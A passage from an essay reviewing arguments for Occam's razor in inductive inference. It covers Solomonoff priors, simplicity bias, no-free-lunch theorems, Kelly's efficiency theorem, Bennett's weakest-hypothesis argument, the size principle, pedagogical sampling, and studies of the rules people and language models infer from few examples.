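Here S(x) is the probability of the data x if they come from source S, and S* is the true source. The inequality holds because a sum of nonnegative terms is at least as large as any one of them. This property, called dominance, means that the average always assigns the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the true source assigns them.

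Dominance limits a predictor's total loss when the true source always produces the same sequence. Suppose the predictor loses −log₂ q bits when it gives the actual next bit a probability of q, so it loses nothing if it was certain of the right answer and one bit if it gave even odds. However long the sequence gets, the total loss never exceeds −log₂ W(S*), where W(S*) is the true source's weight. If that weight is 2⁻³⁰, the limit is 30 bits, so the predictor can give the actual next bit a probability of one half or less at most 30 times.

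The predictor's reliability does not depend on giving shorter programs more weight. If we swap the weights of a 30-bit program and a 40-bit program, the limit on the loss becomes 40 bits for the shorter one and 30 bits for the longer one, and the predictor remains reliable for both. Any other set of positive weights would also work.

Sterkenburg makes this precise using a theorem that Wood, Sunehag and Hutter published in 2013. A source is effective if a program can approximate its probabilities ever more closely from below. The theorem shows that Solomonoff's predictors, taken over all universal machines, are exactly the weighted averages of all effective sources in which the weights are also effective. The argument's conclusion is then that predictors that assume an effective source are reliable if the source is effective, which is true but gives no reason to prefer simplicity.

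In the 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg adds that we can get the same class of predictors without tying the weights to length. Solomonoff's prior weights a program by the probability that flips of a fair coin would produce it. Suppose instead that the coin lands on 1 nine times out of ten. A string of twenty 1s is then about twelve times as likely as a string of two 0s, so a longer program can have more weight than a shorter one. Taken over all suitable universal machines, the biased coin still gives the same class of predictors as the fair one.

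A defender might point out that, whatever the source of a sequence, the weighted average of a set of predictors loses at most −log₂ w more bits than any predictor in the set, where w is that predictor's weight. If the set contains every computable predictor, the average does nearly as well in the long run as any of them. But this guarantee also comes from dominance, and the average itself isn't computable.

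Program length can affect how soon the predictor does well. A prior of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length, leads to small losses on sequences with short programs and allows larger losses on the rest. This is an advantage if the sequences being predicted tend to have short programs, but the argument was supposed to show that they do.

Methods can also have long-run guarantees without looking for anything simple. Strevens gives the example of the nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts a new case from the most similar old ones. A science based on it would have no laws, only an enormous and growing data bank. Strevens also notes that such guarantees justify a method, not the hypothesis it currently recommends. A traveller boarding a plane wants to know that the theory of aerodynamics is probably right, but the guarantee only implies that the method behind the theory will eventually get it right.

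### Processes that mostly produce simple outputs

The case for simplicity would be stronger if real processes did resemble a machine that runs random strings. This is a claim about the world, and we can test parts of it. The argument goes:

1. Many processes turn more or less random inputs into outputs.
2. Such a process produces a typical simple output much more often than a typical complex one.
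3. So if several continuations fit the data, the simplest is the best guess.

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, give both a theoretical reason for the second premise and evidence for it. The reason is that common outputs are easy to describe. Given a description of the process, we can work out how often it produces each output and use short codes for the common ones. An output that comes up once in 1,000 runs then needs only about 11 bits in addition to the description of the process. An output with no short description therefore can't be common, provided that the process itself has a short description. This leads to an approximate upper limit on the probability of an output x:

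$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(x) - b}$$

K̃(x) estimates the Kolmogorov complexity of x. Dingle and colleagues compute it with a compression method that counts the distinct patterns in a string. The constants a and b depend on the process but not on the output. The argument requires a simple, nonlinear process with many outputs and many more inputs than outputs. It also excludes processes whose outputs, like the digits of π, look random to a compression program but aren't.

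Dingle and colleagues tested the limit on several models. They ran the body-clock and trading models on a million random inputs each, and the plant model on every valid rule. There are about 10³³ possible RNA sequences of 55 bases, so they sampled 20,000 at random and used a separate method to estimate how common each resulting shape was.

| Model | Input | Output | Share of outputs that got half of the inputs | Were simple outputs favoured? |
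|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA folding | A sequence of 55 bases | Which bases pair up | Under 0.1% | Yes |
| Body clock | 15 parameters with 8 possible values each | Whether a concentration rises or falls at each of 50 steps | 2% | Yes |
| Financial trading | Random fluctuations | Whether a price is above or below its usual level at each of 40 steps | 0.6% | Yes |
| Plant growth | A growth rule of up to 9 symbols | The branching shape | 3% | Yes |
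| Random matrix | 32 bits | 32 bits | Under 0.1% | No |

In the first four models, the limit on an output's probability fell exponentially as its estimated complexity rose. In the body clock model, most outputs from random inputs had probabilities within a factor of 10 to 100 of the predicted limit.

The random matrix shows that the most important condition is that the rule turning inputs into outputs is itself simple. The matrix is a 32-by-32 grid of randomly chosen 1s and −1s. The model multiplies the input by this grid and records whether each resulting number is negative. A few outputs were far more common than the rest, but they weren't particularly simple. Describing the grid takes 1,024 bits and an output has only 32, so the grid can make certain outputs common regardless of their complexity. When Dingle and colleagues used grids built from one simple repeated row, simple outputs were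 again more common.

We therefore need to know that a process is simple before we can use this argument to expect simple outputs. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes that it is still unclear which systems are biased toward simple outputs. The list of known cases has grown, though. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* mentions protein structures, the outputs of finite-state machines, and neural networks, among others.

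The conclusion also doesn't fully follow from the second premise. The formula gives only an upper limit on an output's probability, so some simple outputs can be rare too. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* finds that outputs with probabilities far below this limit come from unusually simple inputs. Since most inputs are complex, such outputs can't account for much of the total probability.

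Complex outputs can also be more likely as a group because there are so many of them. If each complex output is a thousand times less likely than each simple one, but there are a million times as many complex outputs, the next output will probably be complex. The simplest continuation could then be the best single guess and still be wrong most of the time.

The argument concerns only the output, and a short program can get the output right without being the process that produced it. For example, it may print the folded shape of an RNA molecule without simulating any chemistry, which is enough for someone who only wants the shape. The argument helps even less with recovering the program someone intended. A teacher who sets a number puzzle isn't feeding random inputs into a simple process, so we would need evidence about teachers to know whether they prefer short rules.

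### No free lunch, if every labelling is equally likely

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to contradict the idea that one preference could work across many problems. In the version that David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s, a learner sorts inputs into two classes. Every learner gets exactly 50% of the unseen cases right when its score is averaged over every possible way of labelling the inputs. The three-digit example, where every guess earned 12 points out of 24, is a small case of this. On average, a learner that always picked the longest program would do just as well as one that always picked the shortest.

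The average gives every labelling the same weight. The conclusion depends entirely on this assumption, which Goldblum and colleagues argue is badly wrong about real data. Under a uniform distribution, the chance that we can compress a string by 20 bits or more is below one in 500,000. So if the assumption were true, we could almost never compress the labels in real datasets by that much.

To test this, Goldblum and colleagues trained networks to predict the labels in several datasets of tables and images. For each dataset, they added up the bits needed to correct the network's predictions, store the network, and store the code that runs it. For most of the tables, the total was well below the number of bits needed to store the labels directly, and the image labels were compressible too. They also turned tables on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to small computer-vision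 networks. These networks predicted well even though the order of the pixels meant nothing. A bound based on how far the networks could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy.

This is good evidence against weighting all labellings equally, but weaker evidence for preferring the shortest program that fits. Many priors other than Solomonoff's favour compressible data, and they can disagree about which of two short programs is more likely to be correct. People also collected these datasets because they expected to find a pattern, so the datasets may be more compressible than data in general.

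Another no-free-lunch theorem, which doesn't assume uniformity, shows that for every learner there is some task on which it will probably do badly while another learner does perfectly. Goldblum and colleagues accept this and reply that the tasks we actually meet are the ones that matter. That makes the preference for simplicity an empirical bet, based on evidence from tasks people have already met. Applying that evidence to new tasks requires induction, so it wouldn't persuade someone who doubted induction altogether.

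### Fewer changes of mind

The philosopher Kevin Kelly defends Occam's razor by arguing that starting with the simple answer is the most direct way to reach the correct one, whichever it turns out to be. He does not claim that the simple answer is more likely to be correct.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, consider questions where a new effect may take any amount of time to appear but stays known once it is found. One example is finding the degree of the polynomial behind a set of inexact measurements. A very flat parabola can look like a straight line even in a fairly large sample.

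Suppose the data look straight. Ann says the curve is a line, and Ben says it is a cubic. Both use methods that are sure to reach the truth eventually. If the data go on looking straight, Ben has to switch to a line at some point, or he would never find the truth if the curve was a line. A slight bend could then force him to switch to a quadratic, and a further bend could force him back to a cubic. By then Ben has changed his mind three times, while Ann, who went from line to quadratic to cubic, has changed hers only twice.

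In general, if the true theory is n steps more complex than the simplest one that fits, someone who starts with the true theory may have to change their mind n + 1 times, while someone who starts with the simplest needs at most n changes. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson show that, under some technical conditions, the methods with the best worst case at every level of complexity are exactly those that give either the uniquely simplest answer that fits or no definite answer, and that keep the simplest answer, once given, for as long as it remains the simplest. Picking theories at random can't improve on this, although random choices improve the worst case in games such as rock-paper-scissors.

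The argument depends on judging methods by their worst case. If the curve is a cubic and the data soon show it, Ben was right from the start and never has to change his mind. In the forum discussion *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem*, one participant complains that the rules and the assumption of worst-case data seem designed to make this version of the razor come out best. Another replies that Kelly at least explains how the razor works without assuming that simple theories are more probable. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson consider that assumption circular, since a prior that favoured complex theories would lead to the opposite advice.

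*Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency* (2022) objects that the argument gives us no confidence in what the recommended theories imply about the world. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a theory to make practical predictions, such as an engineer who has to decide today whether a bridge will hold. The online notebook *Occam's Razor* accepts this limitation. It holds that experience flatly contradicts the hope that the truth is simple, and values the razor only as a guide to inquiry.

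Kelly's argument is also little help in choosing between rules such as doubling and the region count. The sixth number will rule out at least one of them, so if these are the only candidates, a learner who starts with the wrong one changes their mind once, whichever it is. Complexity in Kelly's sense is the number of steps Nature could force a learner through, which has no fixed connection with the number of symbols in a formula.

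### Shortness as a stand-in for other facts

Simplicity often seems to help, even if no general argument shows that it should. The philosophers of science John Norton and Elliott Sober argue that an appeal to simplicity usually stands in for assumptions about the subject, and that it works when those assumptions are true.

Sober's best-known example is the reconstruction of evolutionary trees. Biologists often prefer the tree that needs the fewest changes to explain the features of living species. This makes sense if such changes are rare, but it can lead them to choose the wrong tree if changes are common on some branches. So whether the simplest tree is a good guess depends on how evolution works.

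An astronomer fits a parabola or an ellipse to the positions of a new comet because gravity makes comets move along such curves, not just because the formula is short. Many other short formulas would fit a few positions, but the astronomer never considers them. In the number puzzle, a learner who knows that teachers like doubling can rely on that fact and doesn't need to count symbols. Someone who doesn't know it might still guess correctly by choosing the short formula, but only because the rule teachers like happens to have a short formula in this case.

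On this view, we should expect simplicity to fail as a guide where the facts that make it work are different. Marina Dubova and colleagues argued in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025) that science now has important cases of this kind. Some of the most successful models for predicting protein folding or climate are extremely complex. Models with more parameters than data points can also predict new data well, which contradicts the traditional advice to keep models small.

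A learner can prefer simple curves without ruling out complex ones or keeping the number of coefficients small. Goldblum and colleagues show this with polynomials. In Griffiths's demonstration, an eighth-degree polynomial varied wildly when it had only ten points to fit. Goldblum and colleagues also used a high-degree polynomial, but they penalized large coefficients, and the penalty grew with the square of the power each coefficient belonged to. With few data, this polynomial did at least as well as a low-degree one, and with plenty of data it matched an unrestricted high-degree one.

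A program that predicts well may still not be the target. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson point out that the number of ashtrays in a place might accurately predict its cancer rate. A simple formula based on that number could pass every test on new data from similar places and still be badly wrong about the effect of banning ashtrays.

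## General or specific programs, and how the examples were chosen

*The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) separates the length of a hypothesis from its weakness, which is the number of possible cases it allows. A short hypothesis can rule out almost everything anyone has ever seen, as in Bennett's example "all things are blue crabs", while a long one can rule out nothing, such as "either it will rain in Paris on Tuesday or it won't, and either it will snow there on Friday or it won't".

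This distinction matters when a rule accepts some cases and rejects others, or leaves some outputs open. It doesn't help us choose between doubling and the region count, because each gives exactly one value for every term. Suppose a computer accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100, and we know it accepts 2, 8, 16 and 64. "Every number" fits, and so do "even numbers", which allows 50 numbers, and "powers of two", which allows six (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, if we leave out 1).

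### Bennett's argument for the weakest hypothesis

Bennett starts with a finite vocabulary of basic facts. A statement is a set of these facts that can all be true together, and its length is the number of facts in it. Its extension is the set of all statements that contain it, and its weakness is the size of that extension. Adding a fact to a statement makes it longer and can only shrink its extension, so short statements are often weak, but the shortest is not always the weakest. In one of Bennett's examples, the language has six statements, and two hypotheses fit the data. One is the single fact z, which appears in two of the six statements. The other is the pair of facts j and k, which is longer than z but weaker, because j and k appear together in four statements.

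A task consists of some situations, which are incomplete descriptions, and the correct ways to complete them. A hypothesis is correct for a task if the completions it allows in those situations are exactly the correct ones. The examples form a smaller task inside the full one. The learner picks a hypothesis that is correct for the smaller task and hopes that it is also correct for the full one. The proof that the weakest hypothesis has the best chance goes roughly as follows:

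1. All hypotheses that fit the examples allow the same completions in the situations already seen, so they differ only in what they allow elsewhere.
2. Suppose there are N possible completions elsewhere. Any subset of them could be the correct ones, which gives 2ᴺ possible tasks, all equally likely.
3. A hypothesis that allows m of the N completions generalises to 2ᵐ of these tasks.
4. Its chance of generalising is therefore 2ᵐ/2ᴺ, which doubles with every extra completion it allows.

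The third step looks wrong. Suppose N is 3, hypothesis A allows all three completions, and hypothesis B allows only one. According to the proof, A matches all eight possible tasks and B matches two. But under Bennett's own definition, A is correct only if all three completions are correct, because otherwise it allows a wrong one. If the learner will meet all three, A and B each match one of the eight tasks. Every hypothesis then ties, as in the three-digit example. A keeps its advantage only if allowing a wrong completion doesn't count against it, or if the situations where it would allow one never come up.

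The assumption that all tasks are equally likely is also doubtful. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, defends it as impartial, arguing that the environment contains no value judgements beyond what exists and what doesn't, so a theory shouldn't favour any task over another. But Goldblum and colleagues found that the labels in real datasets are far more compressible than a uniform distribution would allow. Bennett accepts that another measure may do better on a selected set of tasks. This is the important case for a learner with little data because, as Griffiths points out, such a learner can guarantee accurate generalisation only if its biases match the problem.

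A very weak hypothesis may also predict very little. Bennett notes that a learner with no data should choose the empty hypothesis, which asserts nothing and so can't be contradicted. A forecast that tomorrow's temperature will be between −90 and 60 degrees is almost certain to be true, but it's too broad to help anyone decide what to wear. Examples make the hypothesis more informative, because it has to exclude the wrong completions in the situations already seen. It excludes completions in a new situation only if its wording happens to apply there too.

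### Adding and multiplying in eight bits

Bennett's experiments are better evidence than the proof, because they count a hypothesis as successful only if it allows all the correct cases and no wrong ones. Each case was a string of four input bits followed by the four-bit result of an addition or a multiplication, which gave 16 correct strings, one for each possible input. The learner saw some of the complete strings and searched for the weakest and the shortest logical formula that fitted them. In the test, the bit at one position was deleted from every string, and the learner had to restore it. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples.

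| Strings seen, out of 16 | Addition: weakest | Addition: shortest | Multiplication: weakest | Multiplication: shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

With 14 examples, only two strings are unseen. Flipping a coin for the missing bit in each would get both right a quarter of the time. The shortest formula did no better than that, but the weakest formula did much better. With six examples, the two formulas were practically equal on addition, where the margin of error was about four percentage points. The fivefold advantage Bennett reports comes from multiplication with six examples, where both formulas nearly always failed. *A Formal Theory of Optimal Learning with Experimental Results*, Bennett's 2025 summary, describes the results as an improvement of 110 to 500%, but the tables show 1.1 to 5 times the success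 rate, which is an improvement of 10 to 400%.

Bennett also measured the share of the 16 correct strings that each formula allowed. With 14 examples of addition, the share was 98% for the weakest formula and 91% for the shortest. This measure is less useful because a formula that allowed every string, including wrong ones, would score 100%.

The theorem can't explain these results, because addition and multiplication are not a random sample of all possible tasks. Both are very regular operations, and weak formulas may suit them for reasons that don't apply to other tasks. Testing this would require many more kinds of task and several vocabularies.

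Bennett argues that short hypotheses often do well because people and evolution have built languages in which weak hypotheses, the ones that really matter, tend to be short. If a language had a separate symbol for every possible fact, each hypothesis would be one symbol long, and length would not help us choose between them. Real vocabularies are finite, and a designer who wants a versatile language will give the short expressions to constraints that apply widely. Shortness and success would then be correlated without one causing the other, just as people who travel by ambulance die more often because they were already badly injured. This fits what happened when we added the symbol R to the formula language, though Bennett's account of how such languages arise is speculative.

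### The size principle

Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, gives nearly the opposite advice. If the examples come at random from the set of numbers the computer accepts, the learner should favour small sets. A set h with |h| members gives each of them a chance of 1/|h| of being the next example, so for n examples X the likelihood is

$$P(X \mid h) = \begin{cases} 1/|h|^n & \text{if every example is in } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

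This is the size principle. In the earlier calculations, every consistent program had a likelihood of 1 because the choice of inputs didn't depend on the target. Here the choice does depend on the target, so each example multiplies the odds for "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50/6, or about 8.3. After 2, 8, 16 and 64, the factor is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800. If the rule were "even numbers", it would be a strange coincidence for all four examples to be powers of two.

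Tenenbaum showed eight people random examples of this kind and asked how likely other numbers were to belong to the same set. After seeing only the number 16, they gave most numbers similar ratings, with 8 a little above 9 and 17 above 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the other powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0.

The size principle has to be combined with a prior, because on its own it always favours the set that contains only the examples. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" has four members, so the four examples favour it over "powers of two" by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. People ignore it because it seems contrived, and Tenenbaum's model leaves it out. The model considers 5,083 sets, each defined by a familiar mathematical property or an interval such as "16 to 23".

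It also averages over all the sets that fit instead of choosing the smallest. Its predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A version that always chose the smallest set accounted for only 47%, because it generalized too narrowly when there was just one example or no obvious rule. A version that ignored the sizes of the sets accounted for 74%.

In Tenenbaum's version, a single example outside the true set gives that set a likelihood of zero. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) avoids this by giving every example a 0.1 chance of being a random number. If the fifth example is 10, Tenenbaum's version rules out "powers of two". In the modified version, the odds in favour of "powers of two" fall from about 4,000:1 to about 210:1, so the learner would still suspect that the 10 was a mistake.

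### Learning a program from one example

Muggleton (2023), in *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example*, applies a similar idea to whole programs. If "alice" becomes "ECILA", what does "bert" become? Most people will say "TREB", after a single example. Muggleton treats a program as a relation between inputs and outputs, and defines its generality g as the probability that a randomly selected input–output pair satisfies it. The best hypothesis H after m examples is the one that minimises

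$$-\ln P(H) + m \ln g(H)$$

The first term is the program's size, defined by its prior probability, and the second rewards it for being specific. If the prior is 2⁻ᴸ for a program of L bits, halving the program's generality offsets one extra bit of length per example. With ten examples, a program half as general as its rival can be ten bits longer and still tie. In the number game, "powers of two" could be up to 12 bits longer than "even numbers" and still win after four examples.

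Trading off length against generality addresses a problem with learning from positive examples alone, which Mark Gold described in 1967. A learner who sees the strings ab, aab and aaab could infer the language of all strings of a's and b's, or one that contains only these three strings. More positive examples can never rule out the first language. Minimising length alone would favour that language, and minimising generality alone would favour a list of the examples.

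Muggleton's program DeepLog searches for a logic program with as few clauses as possible, trying specific programs before general ones. It has a library of 62 basic relations, such as removing the first letter of a list. Given the alice example, it took under a second to learn a five-clause program that reverses and capitalises a word. It also learned an escape plan for a 16-storey building from one example, which gave a starting position on the top floor and the position of the exit, but not the route between them. The resulting program works from three different positions on any floor.

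Muggleton also proves that the expected error after one example is at most 4.66 times the target's generality. For a target with a generality of 0.01, this is less than 5%. But a learner can meet this bound without finding the right program. For such a target, a rule that accepts only the pair alice–ECILA has an error below 1%, because nearly all random pairs are wrong and the rule rejects them, yet it gives no output for "bert".

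Specificity may not rule out "always answer ECILA" either, because that rule also gives just one output for each input. DeepLog's success therefore depends heavily on its library, which Muggleton developed while working on 57 problems.

### Where the examples came from

Choosing the weakest hypothesis and choosing the smallest set suit different kinds of evidence. In Bennett's tasks, the examples show which completions are correct in a given situation and, by implication, which are wrong, so a hypothesis that is too general will eventually allow something the examples rule out. Tenenbaum's and Muggleton's learners see only cases that the target accepts. No such case can contradict the hypothesis "every number", so these learners need another reason to reject it, which the size principle provides.

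Applying the size principle would be a mistake if someone picked numbers at random from 1 to 100 and the computer labeled each one as fitting the rule or not. Suppose the first four numbers happened to be 2, 8, 16 and 64, and all of them fit. This coincidence would be equally unlikely under "powers of two" and "even numbers", because the rule had no influence on which numbers came up, so the odds between the two rules wouldn't change. A learner who already preferred general rules could keep that preference, although the examples wouldn't support it. The two rules disagree about 44 of the 100 numbers, so it would take just over two random numbers on average to tell them apart.

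The same applies to numbers the learner chooses. Someone who suspects "powers of two" and asks about 2, 8, 16 and 64 will hear "yes" four times under either rule. They would learn more by asking about 10, where the answer depends on the rule.

People seem to take only partial account of how the examples were chosen. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when they knew the examples came from the target set than when they didn't, though not consistently.

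### Examples from a teacher

A teacher doesn't choose examples at random from the target set, but looks for ones that will help the learner. Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, express this as a pair of equations:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}, \qquad P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

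The teacher tends to choose examples d that would lead the learner to the right hypothesis h, and the learner assumes this when interpreting them. The number α controls how strongly the teacher prefers the most helpful examples.

We can work this out for a single example, the number 8, if "powers of two" and "even numbers" are the only candidates and equally likely beforehand. We set α to 1 and start with a learner who only checks which rules fit. This learner is undecided after seeing a power of two, but certain of "even numbers" after seeing any other even number. A teacher who has "even numbers" in mind therefore gives each of the 44 other even numbers twice the chance of each of the six powers of two, so the chance of showing 8 is 0.5/(6 × 0.5 + 44), or 1 in 94. A teacher who has "powers of two" in mind has a 1 in 6 chance of showing 8.

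| How someone chose the 8 | Odds for "powers of two" over "even numbers" |
|---|---|
| At random from 1 to 100, after which the computer accepted it | 1 to 1 |
| At random from the numbers the computer accepts | 8.3 to 1 |
| As a teacher, to help the learner find the rule | 15.7 to 1 |

If the teacher expects the learner to reason like this, and the learner knows it, the odds rise to about 123 to 1.

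The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 fits both doubling and the maximum number of regions made by joining points on a circle with straight lines. If a teacher chose the examples, stopping at 16 is evidence for doubling, because a teacher who had the regions in mind would be unlikely to leave out 31, the first number that distinguishes the two rules. But if the numbers come from somebody who counted the regions for up to five points and then got tired, where they stopped is not evidence for either rule.

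Shafto and colleagues tested the model on three kinds of concept. In one test, people had to teach a hidden rectangle by marking points. Teachers tended to mark opposite corners, which identify the rectangle much better than random points inside it. Learners who knew that a teacher had chosen the points drew tighter rectangles around them. The model's predictions also fitted people's choices for the other two kinds, categories with a typical member and systems of causes and effects.

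Yewen Pu and colleagues (2020) built the same reasoning into a program synthesiser in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*. A user had a pattern of coloured shapes on a grid in mind and revealed one square at a time, while the computer searched for the program that drew the pattern. One version accepted any program that matched the revealed squares. The other also took into account whether a helpful user would have revealed those squares for that program rather than another. Users needed fewer squares to communicate their patterns with the second version.

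Calculating what a helpful user would do is slow when there are many programs, because the computer has to compare every program with every possible set of examples. Saujas Vaduguru, Daniel Fried and Yewen Pu avoided this in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* by having two neural networks train each other, one choosing examples and the other guessing the program. On the task of finding text-matching patterns from sample strings, the guessing network did better than one trained on examples not chosen to be helpful, and matched one trained on examples from people.

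A learner who wrongly assumes that the user is a helpful teacher can become very confident in the wrong program. Suppose the user means "even numbers" and types 8 because it is the first even number that comes to mind. A learner who only checks which rules fit is still undecided. A learner who assumes the user chose 8 deliberately to teach the rule gives "powers of two" a probability of 94%, and an extra round of reasoning raises this to over 99%.

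In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan examined this risk for robots that learn a goal from a person's behaviour. They proved that taking the behaviour literally is more robust when the robot may be wrong about whether the person is teaching. Their experiments with human data supported this, and showed that assuming the person is teaching makes the robot's learning sensitive to errors in its model of that person. For a program synthesiser, the safest use of this assumption is probably to decide which program to suggest first, while letting the user check that program on a new input for which its closest rival gives a different output.

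## Which programs people and language models infer from a few examples

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied which rules people find easy to learn. In the standard experiment, pictures differ in a few features that each have two values, such as large or small, and people learn which pictures belong to a group. With three features there are eight possible pictures, so each possible group corresponds to one of the 256 functions in the three-digit example.

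In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman compared how hard groups of objects are to learn with the length of the shortest formula that picks out their members using "and", "or" and "not". People saw drawings of amoebas with features such as a large or small nucleus and had to learn to tell one species from the rest, as Chater describes the task in *The logic of human learning* (2000). Feldman tested every logically distinct kind of species with two, three or four members, using three or four features. People found species with longer formulas harder to learn.

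We can apply the same measure to strings of three digits. "The first digit is 1" mentions one digit. With only "and", "or" and "not", "an odd number of 1s" has to mention digits ten times: the first is 1 and the others are both 1 or both 0, or the first is 0 and exactly one of the others is 1. Ordinary English has the word "odd" for this rule, which is natural for digits but not for the features of an amoeba. So this measure, too, depends on the language used, and Feldman's result suggests that "and", "or" and "not" reasonably approximate the language people use for amoebas.

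People may find a rule easy to learn from a full set of examples but not choose it when a few examples fit several rules. Noah Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A rational analysis of rule-based concept learning*, came closer to testing which rules people prefer. They built a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are logical rules generated by a grammar, and compared its judgements about new objects with people's. The two agreed well, both on average and for individual participants. They also agreed for objects with seven features, which come in 128 kinds, so a few examples leave most kinds unclassified.

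### Rules about lists

Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, studied richer programs, which were rules that turn one list of numbers into another. They showed 389 people up to eleven examples per rule, with 100 rules in all.

One rule repeats every number in a list, so [9, 2] becomes [9, 9, 2, 2]. Nearly all participants worked it out within three examples. Another rule gives the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers, so [1, 7, 8, 2, 5, 6, 1] becomes [8, 7, 1, 4, 5, 1]. About half the participants never worked it out, and the others usually needed three to five examples.

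Rule and colleagues write both rules as programs of about the same length, roughly a dozen symbols each. The second program uses ready-made operations such as "swap" and "cut", so it would be longer in a language without them. It is also hard to find, because a learner can notice that the output always has six numbers, that the fourth is always 4, and that the second number never moves, but each of these observations gives only a small part of the rule.

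In Rule and colleagues' model, a learner can use both ordinary operations and operations that revise programs. For example, it can store the examples word for word and then merge similar lines by putting a variable where they differ. This model fitted people's learning better than competing models did and needed far less search. The rules people learn may therefore depend on which programs they can find in a reasonable time, not just on which are short.

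Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues, in *Think Big, Teach Small* (2021), compared 30 people with GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and with several program-induction systems. They tested eight rules, written as programs of one to eight instructions in a tiny language unlike anything the learners use. Accuracy tended to fall as the programs got longer, and GPT-3 did at least as well as people.

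A short program in that language can still seem strange to a person. One of the eight rules has only four instructions, and in its first example, it turns 0 into 011. Someone who sees only this example might well guess "add 11 at the end", which would turn 10 into 1011, but the actual rule turns 10 into 1.

### Programs behind wrong answers

Most of these studies measure how often learners find the right rule, so they provide little information about the wrong rules learners infer. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct those wrong rules in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*.

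They used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet built around concepts he considers close to innate, such as objects and number. A puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply it to a new grid, filling in the answer cell by cell. An existing dataset contained more than 1,700 people's answers to 800 of these puzzles.

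LeGris and colleagues first removed wrong answers that were probably slips or guesses, such as blank grids, copies of the input, and large grids with only one or two wrong cells. That left 7,402 wrong attempts. For each different wrong answer, the method then works as follows:

1. Take a program that solves the puzzle correctly, written in a language with 160 operations designed for ARC.
2. Show a language model the puzzle, the correct program and the wrong answer, and ask it to change a few lines so that the program produces the wrong answer. Do this 15 times, with a limit of two, four or eight changed lines.
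3. Delete any lines that no longer affect the output.
4. Run each program and keep it only if it produces the wrong answer. (For grids of ten or more cells, up to two cells may differ.)

This procedure found at least one program for 49% of the wrong attempts. A person would produce these attempts by exactly following a slightly altered version of the correct program.

In one puzzle, the right answer colours the odd one out red and every other shape blue. The most common wrong answer colours the rightmost shape red instead. That rule fits the first two examples, where the odd one out is on the right, but fails on the third. In another puzzle, the solver must find which of eight rotations and reflections of a small pattern matches some loose cells around it. Two of the common wrong answers just flip the pattern or turn it upside down, which makes fourteen lines of the correct program unnecessary.

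### Checking that the method doesn't create the simplicity

The programs that produced wrong answers were shorter than the correct ones, but the method favours short programs because an edit can replace a line but not add one, and the clean-up in step 3 can only delete lines. LeGris and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure on correct answers as a control, asking the language model for edits that would produce the right grid.

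| Source of the correct programs | Shortening for wrong answers | Shortening for correct answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people (400 puzzles) | 19.1% | 5.2% | 13.9 points |
| Written by a language model (361 puzzles) | 24.3% | 2.7% | 21.5 points |

The effect was larger for more complicated puzzles. The statistical model predicts that a wrong answer's program will be 5.8% shorter if the correct program has 7 lines, and 15.7% shorter if it has 28.

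The control removes some of the bias, but perhaps not all. The correct program already produces the correct answer, so the language model has to change something important only when it must produce a wrong answer. That change may disconnect other lines even if the person's rule was no simpler than the correct one. A stricter control would use wrong answers from programs known to be as long as the correct one. The method also can't find rules more elaborate than the correct one, as LeGris and colleagues acknowledge, and some of the unexplained half may come from such rules.

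A language model proposed all these programs, so its biases may have affected which ones were found. Running each program filters out those that don't work. LeGris and colleagues also tested every possible one-line change to the human-written programs, more than 16 million in all. The language model had already found 89% of the changes that reproduced a person's answer, so it missed few of the simplest changes.

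But a program that produces the same wrong answer as a person isn't necessarily the one the person used. A wrong answer is a single example that several programs can fit, and the method found a median of two per answer. When LeGris and colleagues tested it on 148 wrong answers made by programs they had altered themselves, it recovered the exact program in only about two-thirds of cases. In most of the others, it found a different program with the same output. The reconstructed programs are therefore better evidence of the kinds of errors people make than of what any one person was thinking.

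### Most wrong rules contradicted an example

Each reconstructed program can also run on the puzzle's examples, which shows whether the person could have ruled it out.

| Examples the program reproduced | Share of the explained wrong attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 77.4% |
| Some but not all | 20.9% |
| All | 1.7% |

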